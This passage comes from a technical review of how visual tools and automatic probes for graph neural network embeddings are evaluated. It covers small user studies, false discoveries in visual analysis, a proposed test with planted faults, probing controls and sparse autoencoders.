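| I would use it to diagnose errors in future | 4.08 |
| It helps me analyse the causes of error patterns | 3.92 |
| It is easy to learn and use | 3.67 |

The ratings fall as the task gets harder, from seeing the data to finding patterns to explaining them. The differences are small. Together, the 12 experts gave the statement about the overview 54 of a possible 60 points and the one about causes 47. But the order is plausible, because the case study they had just seen also ended with an untested explanation. Only seven of the 12 agreed that the tool was easy to learn and use. The experts were also slightly more willing to recommend it than to use it themselves, which might be politeness.

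For BiaScope, Rissaki and colleagues interviewed two of their own collaborators and two other researchers from Northeastern University's Network Science Institute, where some of the designers also work. The four filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average was 83.125. On a common interpretation of the scale, this is "good" and anything above 85 is "excellent". With only four people, small changes in their answers could change the label. One step up on one item adds 2.5 points to a person's score, so if each person had answered a single item one step more favourably, the average would have been 85.6, which is "excellent".

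The only participant in LatentFlow's case studies was a chemist with about seven years of experience who helped develop the tool and met the designers twice a week. Liu and colleagues don't claim that this chemist's needs are typical. Someone who helped develop a tool knows it far better than a new user would, so the case studies can't show how well a new user could work with it.

The developers of DataFly and GNN-VIEW, both from 2026, haven't tested whether analysts reach better conclusions with their tools either.

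### What praise and case studies can show

Small studies like these are good for finding usability problems. If a problem affects half of all users, the chance that none of five participants runs into it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Four of CorGIE's five participants needed help with a setting hidden in a drop-down menu, and BiaScope's experts pointed out that they couldn't load their own embeddings.

A case study can also show that a kind of finding is possible. Using GNNLens, an expert found four papers in Cora-ML that were probably mislabeled, and that finding doesn't depend on how the tool compares with other methods. But a case study doesn't show how often a tool succeeds, because developers naturally publish their best examples. If only two of 20 sessions lead to something interesting, the resulting paper can look just like one about a tool that works every time.

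Praise is harder to interpret because participants have usually just watched the designers demonstrate the tool, and they give their opinions to the same designers. One question for BiaScope's experts was whether they saw value in "our tool", and it would have been awkward to say no.

Rissaki and colleagues came closer to a comparison when they asked the experts how they would do the same work without BiaScope. Most said it would be tedious and error-prone. They may well be right, but they were comparing BiaScope with writing everything from scratch. One expert liked it mainly because "I do not want to implement any of these things". A notebook with the fairness scores already computed would also save much of that work, so comparing BiaScope with such a notebook would be a fairer test of what the linked views add.

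Some evaluations measure speed instead. Boggust and colleagues tested the Embedding Comparator with 15 participants and found that it sped up comparisons. This is a benefit if the conclusions are correct, but an analyst who works twice as fast with the same error rate also reaches twice as many wrong conclusions per hour.

In *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, Hullman and Gelman (2021) make a similar complaint about visual analysis tools in general. Researchers commonly measure task time, errors and user satisfaction, even when the tool is meant to support reasoning under uncertainty. They also often count the "insights" a user reports, but rarely ask how strongly the user believes an insight, let alone check whether it is true.

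### How often the eye is wrong

An analyst who looks at enough groups will find a striking one by chance. If a GCN misclassifies 185 of Cora's 1,000 test papers and the errors are scattered at random, a group of 20 papers contains 3.7 errors on average and has only about a 2% chance of containing eight or more. But if the analyst goes through all 1,000 papers in 50 groups of 20, the chance that at least one group has eight or more errors is over 60%. That group would have more than twice the average error rate, and most analysts could think of a reason for it.

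CorGIE can show how two groups differ on each of Cora's 1,433 words. If a difference counts as notable when it would occur by chance 5% of the time, two random groups could differ notably on as many as 72 words.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured its effect on people who use visual tools in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*. They made artificial datasets so that they would know which patterns were real. They then asked 28 moderately experienced analysts to explore the data with an interactive tool and write down any observations they considered reliable. More than 60% of the observations were false.

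Garg and Wang's lecture slides, *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (2022), describe the design in more detail. The two datasets were about sleep and shopping. The sleep data had ten attributes, such as stress and average hours of sleep, and the researchers built in five related pairs. To check claims about averages or the shape of a distribution, they generated 100 million records from the same model and tested the claims on those records.

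The share of false observations depends heavily on how many real patterns the data contains. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, so if only five of those pairs are related, someone who picks a pair at random and calls it related will be wrong 89% of the time. The analysts evidently did better than that. With more real relationships in the dataset, the same analysts would probably have made a smaller share of false observations.

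Analysts reported an average of about 5.5 observations each. Using eye tracking, recordings and interviews, the researchers identified another 22 comparisons per person, four times as many, that the analysts had made but not reported, usually because they found nothing interesting. A reader who sees only the reported observations can't tell that these other comparisons were made.

The researchers then ran statistical tests on the reported observations. When they used the same data the analyst had explored, 11% of the observations that passed were false. With a fresh dataset, this fell to 4.6%, close to the 5% that the tests were set to allow. Most of the false observations would have failed even a simple test, so running any test at all gave the largest improvement. The multiple comparisons problem seems to explain the smaller gap between 11% and about 5%.

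It isn't clear how well these numbers apply to graph models. The analysts explored ordinary tables of made-up data, where expert knowledge is little use. A GNN developer can read the titles of misclassified papers and notice that a pattern makes no sense. But a tool like CorGIE offers far more groups and comparisons than a table with ten columns, which gives more chances to find a false pattern. None of the evaluations of graph tools above counted false findings, so we don't know whether an analyst using GNNLens would be wrong 10% of the time or 60%.

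### Can analysts be more careful?

*Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the 60% figure with a lower one from an earlier study by Battle and Heer. Participants in that study used Tableau, a commercial visualization program, to answer specific questions, such as which of four parts of an aircraft was damaged most often. At most 25% of the answers were wrong, and Battle and Heer concluded that the participants were cautious. They suspected that their participants were better with data and that focused questions leave less room for false patterns.

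People working on GNNs ask both focused questions, such as "Which class has the highest error rate?", and open ones, such as "What is wrong with this model?" Visual tools are mainly for open questions, where false patterns are a greater risk.

Sarma and colleagues had two objections to the 2018 experiment. The analysts had no reason to be cautious, because a false observation cost them nothing, and the charts didn't show how uncertain the data were. They therefore ran an experiment with 180 online participants, who judged whether sales regions were profitable. Each region had 200 stores, but its chart was based on only 20 of them. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once and scored points as follows:

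| | Region is profitable | Region is not profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Participant marks it as profitable | +50 | −150 |
| Participant marks it as not profitable | −40 | +10 |

Under these rules, it pays to mark a region as profitable only if the probability that it is profitable exceeds 64%.

A third of the participants saw a dot for each store. Another third saw the average with a 50% confidence interval, and the rest saw a curve of how likely different values of the average were. The researchers compared all three groups' decisions with those of a statistical test that does not account for the number of charts. In their data, 70% of the regions were unprofitable and the test would wrongly approve a quarter of those, so about 17.5% of its decisions should be false positives.

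Participants who saw only dots made more false positives than this test did. Those who saw the interval or the curve made fewer, in 10% to 15% of all decisions. The points were meant to encourage participants to be wrong about no more than 25% of the regions they marked as profitable, but all three groups exceeded that limit. False positives also didn't become rarer as the number of charts rose from 12 to 20, so participants probably weren't adjusting for how many charts they looked at.

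These participants weren't professional analysts, and the charts were simpler than anything in a graph tool, but the result suggests an easy improvement. When an analyst brushes a group of nodes, the tool could show an interval alongside the group's error rate. For eight errors in 20 papers, a 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the analyst would see how imprecise an estimate from 20 papers is. But that interval still excludes the overall error rate of 18.5%, so an analyst who forgot about the other 49 groups would take the result for a real effect.

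Showing individual items instead of averages may also help. Hullman and Gelman describe two online experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which novices wrote down what they could conclude from samples of data. Those who saw only averages were more than five times as likely to claim an effect without mentioning its size as those who saw individual data points. Those who saw individual points were also less confident, by six points out of 100, and paid more attention to whether a chart showed 50 records or 1,000. Graph tools that merge nodes into clusters, such as GNNLens and LatentFlow, may therefore make users overconfident.

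### Correcting for everything the analyst looked at

The safest remedy is to confirm each finding on data not used in the exploration, as *VizRec* (2018) points out for systems that recommend charts automatically. But data are limited, and analysts can't set aside a new sample for every pattern.

Findings are also harder to confirm on a graph. An analyst could explore half of Cora's test papers and check the findings on the other half, but papers in one half cite papers in the other, and the GNN mixes their vectors. If some feature of one neighbourhood misleads the model, it will cause errors in both halves. The analyst can therefore use the second half to confirm that a cluster of errors isn't due to chance. To show that the same problem occurs elsewhere, the analyst would need another part of the network or a different graph.

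Another remedy is to count all the comparisons, including those that the analyst didn't report. Zgraggen and colleagues did this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the share of false discoveries below a chosen level, such as 5%. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ comparisons from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least as strong if there were no real effect.) It then finds the largest $i$ for which

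$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts the $i$ comparisons with the smallest p-values.

Suppose an analyst looks at 25 groups of nodes and reports five of them, with p-values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, while the other 20 all have p-values above 0.1. If only the five reported groups count, $m$ is 5 and the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so all five pass. If all 25 groups count, the limits for the same five are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.01, and only the first two pass. In the 2018 experiment, counting everything reduced the share of false discoveries to 6%, almost as low as with a fresh dataset.

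It is hard to know what to count as a test. The researchers used eye tracking and interviews, which working analysts would not accept. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes that the software treat every chart as a hypothesis unless the user decides otherwise. Garg and Wang summarise the default rules, under which a chart of the whole dataset is not a test, but a chart of a filtered part tests the hypothesis that the filter makes no difference.

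In a tool with linked views, every brushed group is a filter, so the software could log each one automatically. But it shouldn't treat them all alike, because an analyst may brush dozens of groups just to get a feel for the data, and counting all of those would make it nearly impossible for a real but modest pattern to pass. Focusing a group in CorGIE is more deliberate than brushing it, so it might be better to count focused groups, though that would miss patterns that the analyst dismissed at a glance.

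The standard corrections also assume, as *VizRec* notes, that the list of tests was fixed before anyone saw the data. But an analyst chooses the next group based on how the last one looked. The 6% is encouraging, but it comes from a single experiment and isn't a guarantee.

Other remedies are meant to make the analyst think harder before accepting a pattern. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023), people consider what they already believe about a relationship before drawing conclusions from a chart of it. This makes them less likely to trust an extreme sample. The experiments used simple scatterplots from known models. An analyst of a GNN could similarly write down where they expect the errors to be, and why, before colouring the embedding plot by correctness.

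Hullman and Gelman see every exploratory chart as a comparison with some expectation, usually unstated. They recommend that tools let analysts state the expectation and display it. To check a cluster of misclassified papers, the tool could shuffle the "wrong" marks among the papers 19 times, draw a plot for each shuffle, and hide the real plot among them. If the errors are random, an analyst who hasn't seen the real plot has only a 5% chance of picking it out. Success wouldn't be very surprising, because papers that cite each other often share errors. The test is therefore mainly a guard against reading meaning into pure noise.

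### A test with planted faults

The researchers in the 2018 experiment could count false observations because they had built the datasets and knew what they contained. The same approach would work for graph tools. An organiser would plant ten faults in a dataset or model, and analysts would try to find them.

On Cora, the organiser could give 30 papers on one narrow subject the wrong label, delete most of the citations inside one community, or blank out the words of every paper from one source. The organiser could also plant a false clue, such as an extra word added to every training paper on genetic algorithms and to no other paper. The organiser has to retrain the model and check that each fault changes its behaviour, because otherwise analysts would have nothing to find in the model.

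Three groups of analysts then get the same model and the same amount of time. The first uses the visual tool. The second uses a notebook with the graph, embeddings, labels and predictions already loaded, so that the test doesn't just measure how fast people can write code. The third gets only a list of nodes sorted from highest to lowest loss. A node's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A paper whose label gets a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one whose label gets 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 and appears higher on the list.

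The third group matters because a sorted list takes almost no work to make. If it does as well as an elaborate interface, few developers will need the interface. The list will probably help analysts find wrong labels, since the model's predictions often differ from them, but it probably won't help them find the false clue, because papers that contain the extra word get the right prediction and a low loss. The choice of faults could therefore determine which group does best. Someone other than the tool's designers should choose the faults, and the results should show how each group did on each type.

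The two main measures are recall, the share of planted faults that the analyst finds, and precision, the share of reported faults that are real. If an analyst reports eight faults and six are real, recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and precision is 6/8 = 0.75. Invented results for one analyst from each group show why both are necessary:

| | Faults reported | Real | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
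| Visual tool | 8 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Notebook | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| List sorted by loss | 12 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Which analyst did best depends on the penalty for a false alarm. If each real fault earns one point and each false alarm loses three, as in the experiment with sales regions, the notebook scores highest with 5 points, against 0 for the visual tool and −12 for the list. If a false alarm loses only a quarter of a point because it's quick to check, the visual tool scores highest with 5.5, against 5 for the notebook and 4.5 for the list. The organiser should tell the analysts the penalty in advance, or some will report every vague suspicion while others report only what they are certain of.

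Evaluators should also define beforehand what counts as finding a fault. A reasonable rule is to require the analyst to identify more than half of the affected nodes. Explaining the cause should be scored separately, because a tool might well help with one task and be useless for the other. Experts rated GNNLens lower for analysing causes than for finding patterns.

Cora has faults of its own, including labels that are probably wrong. An analyst who correctly reports one of these would get a lower precision score. To prevent this, judges who don't know which group an analyst was in should review every report that doesn't match a planted fault. Giving some analysts a version of the data without planted faults would also help show how many problems they report anyway.

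The test would need more people than the existing evaluations had. Suppose analysts find four faults on average with the notebook and six with the visual tool, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of two. The test would then need about 17 analysts per group, or 51 across the three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level. With five per group, the chance would be less than one in three. Fewer people would be enough if each analyst used all three methods on different datasets, in varying order, because differences in skill between analysts would largely cancel out.

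The training should use a separate dataset, since a demonstration on the test data could show people where to look. It should also give analysts enough time to learn the tool. Five of the 12 experts didn't agree that GNNLens was easy to learn and use, while many developers have used notebooks for years. That alone would favour the notebook in a short test. It might be worth repeating the comparison after the analysts have used the tool for a few weeks.

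Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, particularly if they are large and clear-cut. The organiser could copy some from real cases, such as the duplicate records in Cora-ML or the edge across Wales in the ocean model. This would still miss the faults nobody has thought of, which are the main reason for browsing an embedding. Those are most likely to appear in the unmatched reports. If the judges confirm several real faults that only the analysts with the visual tool found, that would be good evidence for the tool, even if its score on the planted faults was no better.

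## Probing an embedding automatically

An analyst can also test an embedding in a notebook, without looking at it. The usual method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts one named property of each node from its embedding. If the probe works on nodes it wasn't trained on, the embedding contains information about that property. Probes are commonly used to study language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews both their promise and their shortcomings.

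### The procedure

1. Freeze the GNN so that its weights no longer change, and save every embedding.
2. Choose a property with known values, such as a node's degree, its community, a user's gender, or whether a molecule contains a ring.
3. Split the nodes (or graphs) into a training set and a test set.
4. Train a small classifier or regressor on the training embeddings.
5. Score it on the test set.

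For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe is

$$P(z_i = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the frozen embedding of node $i$, $z_i$ is 1 if the node has the property, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts only $b$ and the weights $w$, one for each dimension of the embedding. To predict a number, such as degree, the probe leaves out $\sigma$.

In the chain of four papers, B–A–C–D, the embeddings after one layer were A (0.74, 0), B (0.91, 0), C (0.33, 0.41) and D (0, 0.91). With $w = (-1, -1)$ and $b = 0.82$, the sum inside the brackets is 0.08 for A and C and −0.09 for B and D, so the probe picks out A and C, the two papers with two citations each. Citation counts weren't among the features, but they affected the embeddings because the GCN scales each message by neighbour counts.

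The usual score for a numerical property is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the probe}}{\text{variance of the property}}$$

The variance is the average squared error from predicting the average for every node. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On test data the score can be negative, which means the probe did worse than predicting the average.

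### Three controls

Suppose that a probe predicts whether a Cora paper has at least four citations, and is right for 90% of the test papers. That sounds good, but it needs some comparisons. These results are invented:

| Input to the probe | Property | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GCN's embeddings | Real | 0.90 |
| Trained GCN's embeddings | Shuffled among the papers | 0.55 |
| The papers' words | Real | 0.60 |
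| Untrained GCN's embeddings | Real | 0.88 |

The first comparison is with the shuffled property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) calls the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity, which here is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Since one shuffle may be lucky, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the control ten times and averages the results. For numerical properties, it reports the share of the control's error that the real probe removes. If the average error for degree is 1.2 with the real values and 4.0 with shuffled ones, the share is 1 − 1.2/4.0 = 0.70.

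The control's accuracy of 0.55 is probably what it would get by always giving the more common answer, since shuffled values can't help it with new papers. Hewitt and Liang's control was more demanding because each word kept its random label wherever it appeared, so a powerful probe could memorise the labels. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at predicting parts of speech, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

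*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property. But a GNN can encode a property without learning it. In the table, the words alone give only 0.60, so most of the information comes from the edges. The untrained GCN gets 0.88, so training added only 0.02. This is expected for citation counts. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that nearly every modern GNN recommender builds degree into its formula through the same kind of scaling.

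### Neighbours on both sides of the split

If the analyst splits the nodes at random, most test nodes have neighbours in the training set. Message passing makes neighbours' embeddings similar, and neighbours often share the property too. *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) found that in roughly 90% of Cora's neighbourhoods, all the neighbours had the same value of the attribute examined. A probe can then score well just by recognising which part of the graph a node comes from.

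For example, a network might have 17 tight communities, each colored entirely red or blue by a coin toss. In 16 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 17 points in any way unless they lie in a special arrangement. With a random split, every community has members in the training set, so a linear probe can score close to 100% on a property assigned by chance. If the analyst holds out whole communities instead, the probe scores about 50% on average.

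To split by community, the analyst runs a community-detection algorithm, puts each community entirely in either the training set or the test set, and repeats the test with different communities held out. A few edges still connect the two sets, but far fewer than with a random split. The method doesn't work when the probe is meant to predict the community itself, because it would have no training examples of the held-out communities.

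Communities are also among the things an embedding is most likely to retain. Chuang and Chaintreau cite researchers who reconstructed graphs from their embeddings and found that communities usually survived, while individual edges and the density of triangles were often lost.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses two controls that would suit graphs well if communities replaced positions in a chain of reasoning. The first gives every node in a community the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the community. The second shuffles the real labels within each community, which preserves the community averages. If the real probe scores 0.90 and the second control scores 0.87, the probe has learned little about individual nodes.

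### Molecules and untrained networks

*Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) compared two message-passing GNNs, GCN and GIN (the graph isomorphism network), with four graph transformers, which can also pass information between distant atoms. All six models had learned to predict an electronic property of molecules. The researchers trained linear probes on 100,000 molecules and tested them on 20,000 others.

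For substructures such as benzene rings, they reported AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random molecule with the substructure above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For the molecules' three-dimensional shape they used $R^2$, and some of those probes failed to converge:

| Model | Substructures (AUC): untrained | Trained | 3D shape ($R^2$): untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
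| GCN | 0.905 | 0.925 | – | – |
| GIN | 0.897 | 0.799 | −0.55 | −139.4 |
| Graphormer | 0.975 | 0.965 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| GRPE | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GraphGPS | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| TokenGT | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

For substructures, four of the six models did slightly or considerably better before training than after. Adding up the atoms' raw features gave a score of 0.844, partly because those features include whether an atom belongs to a ring. The transformers' high scores therefore come from their design and input much more than from anything they learned about chemistry.

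Training greatly improved the shape scores of three of the transformers, although none of the models received three-dimensional coordinates. GIN's score of −139.4 mostly shows that the probe failed, since it would have scored higher by ignoring the embedding and predicting the average.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also made pairs of molecules by removing one substructure and filling the gap with hydrogen. When they removed a nitro group, the embeddings shifted in nearly the same direction each time, and a linear probe separated the two versions with an AUC of 0.99. Comparing these pairs controls for the rest of the molecule, but the edited version is also smaller, so part of the shift could come from the change in size. Removing a different group with the same number of atoms would show how much of the shift is due to size.

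In the newer *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed SynFlowNet, a graph transformer that designs molecules step by step, using embeddings of 32,054 molecules and eleven chemical properties. In the version of August 2026, the shuffled-label controls scored at chance, as they should. The scores hardly changed when the researchers put all molecules with the same core structure in the same set, much like a split by community.

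However, an untrained copy of the network did essentially as well. For drug-likeness, $R^2$ was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without, and the largest gain on any property was 0.036. Training did change the model, since only the trained version can generate drug-like molecules that chemists could make, but the probes didn't test for what it had learned. Without the untrained copy, readers could easily have mistaken the same scores for evidence of chemical knowledge.

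### Counting squares

Probes can also test for properties of a graph's structure. *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning* (2024) uses separate probes for nodes, the paths between them and larger structures. In *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) tested whether GNNs solve an artificial task in the expected way.

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues used 2,000 graphs, each containing a three-by-three grid, a house, or both, and the GNN had to recognise the graphs with both. A grid has four squares and a house has one, so a graph with five squares must contain both. Of all the properties probed, the number of squares consistently had the highest $R^2$, and they took this as confirmation that it is the property that matters for the task.

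But an embedding that contained only the correct answer would also score well. Suppose that half the graphs contain both shapes, a quarter only a grid and a quarter only a house. A probe given only the answer would predict five squares for the first half and 2.5 for the rest. Its average squared error would be 1.125, against a variance of 2.69, for an $R^2$ of 0.58. A GNN could reach this score by recognising the two shapes separately, without counting squares. Probing only the graphs that contain one shape would be more informative, because the answer is the same for all of them.

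Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also probed a GIN that predicts whether drugs are toxic. After the model combined the atoms' embeddings, probes predicted the average degree with an $R^2$ of 0.81 and the spectral radius, a measure of overall connectivity, with an $R^2$ of 0.74. In the last layer they probed, the $R^2$ for the spectral radius was only 0.07, and the probe for average degree failed to converge. They connect both properties to toxicity, but an untrained GIN might encode them too, and the low score near the output gives some reason to doubt that the model's prediction depends on them.

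### Recovering gender and region

Developers can use probes to check whether an embedding reveals something about people that it shouldn't. BiaScope's group score covers only who gets recommended, while a probe tests whether the embedding contains the information. The probe is the stricter test, because embeddings that lead to equal treatment of groups in one task may still cause unfair results in another.

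Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations*, used two samples of about 67,000 users each from Pokec, a Slovak social network. They trained a logistic probe on 80% of the users and tested it on the rest. They then tried to remove the sensitive information by giving edges different weights in training and penalising predictions that depended on the attribute. The scores are equivalent to accuracy:

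| Sample and embedding method | Attribute | Ordinary embedding | Debiased | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, graph attention network | Gender | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| | Region | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Pokec-n, node2vec | Gender | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| | Region | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Region is much easier to recover than gender, probably because people mostly befriend others nearby. Debiasing removed well over half of the advantage over random vectors, but a probe could still recover region fairly often. (Wang and colleagues also tested age, where random vectors scored 0.0007. That is a poor baseline, since random guessing among 100 ages would give 0.01.)

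They split the users at random, so the region probe could rely on a user's friends. That is the right test for privacy, because someone who knows where some users live could use the embeddings to work out where their friends live. A split by community would better test whether the embedding represents region in a way that carries over to unfamiliar parts of the network.

### A property that a picture hides

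Wang and colleagues also made t-SNE plots of GCN embeddings for Pokec-n. The regions formed clear clusters before debiasing and blended together afterward, and they presented this as the effect of removing region information. A blended plot is weak evidence that the information is gone. With node2vec on the same sample, a probe still predicted region correctly 63% of the time after debiasing.

A probe can detect a property that a picture of the embedding does not show. In a small example, eight nodes have the embeddings (±10, ±5, ±1), one for each combination of signs, and a node has the property if its third number is positive. A linear probe with $w = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = 0$ classifies all eight correctly.

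PCA keeps the first two directions, which account for 125/126 (99.2%) of the variance. The plot shows only four dots, each containing one node with the property and one without. t-SNE and UMAP are unlikely to do better, because they try to keep near neighbours together. Every node's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 2, has the opposite value, and the next nearest is 10 away, so a plot that preserves neighbours will put nodes with opposite values side by side.

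A plot of the third principal component would show two separate groups. In 16 dimensions, though, the relevant direction could be any combination of the axes, and the probe uses the labels to find it.

### Present but unused, or absent

Suppose the GNN's output layer multiplies those embeddings by (1, −1, 0). Each embedding's third number then has no effect on any prediction, but the probe still recovers the property perfectly. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn against assuming that a model uses what it encodes. They cite research in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task didn't require.

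One way to test for use is to remove the probe's direction from each embedding,

$$h_i' = h_i - \frac{w \cdot h_i}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and run the rest of the GNN. In the example, this sets the third number to zero and no prediction changes. If predictions do change in a real model, the analyst should also remove a few random directions of similar size, in case any change would have had that effect.

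A failed probe is just as easy to misread, because a linear probe's failure shows only that it found no linear way to read off the property. Suppose that nodes at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a property, and nodes at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) don't. No straight line gets more than three of the four right, but a probe that can multiply the two coordinates gets them all.

Sometimes we can show that the information is absent. If all nodes have the same features, ordinary message passing can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node has two identical-looking neighbours. The two graphs get the same embedding, so no probe can tell them apart.

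*A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) makes this argument for models of optimisation problems. On pairs of graphs that a standard test can't tell apart, the embeddings stayed identical as the model grew from 10,000 to 2.5 million parameters, and nonlinear probes failed to recover structural properties. The same probes succeeded once the model's input also included information from random walks, so the probes didn't cause the earlier failure. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the original embeddings lacked the structural information than a single low probe score would be.

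### Describing single neurons

An analyst can start with a neuron (one dimension of an embedding) and search for a description of the nodes that activate it, rather than choosing a property first and searching for it. This makes more sense after a function like ReLU, which keeps the embedding from being freely rotated.

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built descriptions of neurons from simple statements such as "is next to a nitrogen atom", joined by "and", "or" and "not". To score a description, they divided the number of nodes that both fit it and strongly activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. They then multiplied the result by the share of the neuron's activation that falls on nodes fitting the description.

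For example, suppose nodes 1 to 4 activate a neuron with strengths 1, 3, 3 and 3, and the description fits nodes 2 to 5. Three of the five nodes both activate the neuron and fit the description, which gives 0.6. Those three nodes account for nine of the ten units of activation, which gives 0.9, so the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, one neuron responded to carbon rings and at least three responded to nitro groups, both known signs of mutation-causing molecules. On a dataset of film collaborations, many neurons perfectly matched simple rules about degree, the number of links a person has. One responded to people with at most seven links and indicated action films, while another responded to people with at most five and indicated romance. The neurons that most influenced predictions usually scored around 0.5, so even the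 best descriptions fitted them only roughly.

Neurons also became harder to describe with longer training. MUTAG models trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy but clearly different scores. Xuanyuan and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. It could also mean that some of the tidy descriptions come from the architecture and the input, as with the chemical probes, and fade as the model learns. Running the search on an untrained GNN would help settle this. The search also tries many descriptions, so the best one needs to be tested on graphs that weren't used to choose it.

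### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* describes itself as the first systematic study of how features share dimensions in GNNs. Sparse autoencoders try to separate such features. They approximate each embedding as

$$h_i \approx W\alpha_i + b$$

where $W$ contains many more feature vectors than the embedding has dimensions, but only a few numbers in $\alpha_i$ are nonzero. Nobody has to name a feature in advance, although someone has to interpret it afterwards.

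In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied this to GraphCast, a GNN that forecasts weather on a mesh of 40,962 nodes. They turned the 512 numbers at each node in the eighth of 16 layers into 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at once. They then trained a separate probe on each feature to detect tropical cyclones.

The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. F1 combines precision and recall. If the two were equal, the feature would find about half of the cyclone nodes, and about half of the nodes it flagged would be wrong. That is impressive when only roughly one node in 10,000 is a cyclone node. But a linear probe could combine all 512 numbers, so beating single neurons doesn't show that the autoencoder is better than an ordinary probe.

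Features from an untrained GraphCast also followed daily and seasonal cycles, so those cycles alone aren't evidence of learning. The untrained features mainly marked particular regions, while the trained ones looked much more like weather. Two trained features tracked Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast doesn't receive as input. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that this is only a correlation, and many other things in polar regions follow the same yearly cycle.

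Increasing the strength of the cyclone feature during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida made the predicted storm stronger, and reducing it made the storm weaker. The storm's path stayed roughly the same except with the largest increase, which produced an unrealistic storm. These results are good evidence that the feature affects the forecast, and a probe alone can't provide such evidence.

Such simple changes don't always work. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu and Glatt (2026) tried to correct the timing of a GNN that simulates fluid flow. Scaling features or holding them at fixed values failed, so they developed a method that follows the flow's rhythm. With that method, sparse features worked better than PCA directions or the raw embedding.

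The features may not be reproducible, either. A S and colleagues trained autoencoders with different random seeds on the same SynFlowNet embeddings. In one run, separate features responded to fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. But when they matched each feature to its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.237, barely above the 0.214 for random vectors. Only 2.7% of the features had a similarity above 0.5. Since the embeddings were the same, these differences came from the autoencoders alone. They haven't yet trained an autoencoder on the untrained network, so it isn't known whether the halogen features depend on SynFlowNet's training.

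## Dividing the work between automatic search and human inspection

A developer with limited time to examine a GNN can use a visual tool or run automatic checks. The automatic checks include probes and methods that search for groups of nodes with many errors or for nodes whose labels look wrong.

| | Visual inspection | Automatic methods |
|---|---|---|
| Must the question be known beforehand? | No | Yes for a probe. The other methods need only a type of fault, such as high error or a wrong label |
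| Coverage | The groups that the analyst happens to open | Every node with the necessary data |
| Repeatability | Low, because analysts select different groups and read them differently | High with the same data, settings and random seed, though people may read the output differently |
| Control of false findings | Hard, because someone has to count every group the analyst looked at | Easier, with shuffled labels and held-out nodes |
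| Human time | Hours per model | Minutes to start the program, then hours to read the results |
| Problem cases it tends to miss | Faults spread thinly over many nodes, and patterns that the projection hides | Faults that don't raise the measured error, such as a false clue that also works on the test set |

### Searching for groups with many errors

Slice discovery automatically searches for slices, which are subsets of the data that share a trait and on which the model does worse than average. Nobody has to name the trait first. *Domino* (2022), a slice discovery method, lists graphs among the possible inputs.

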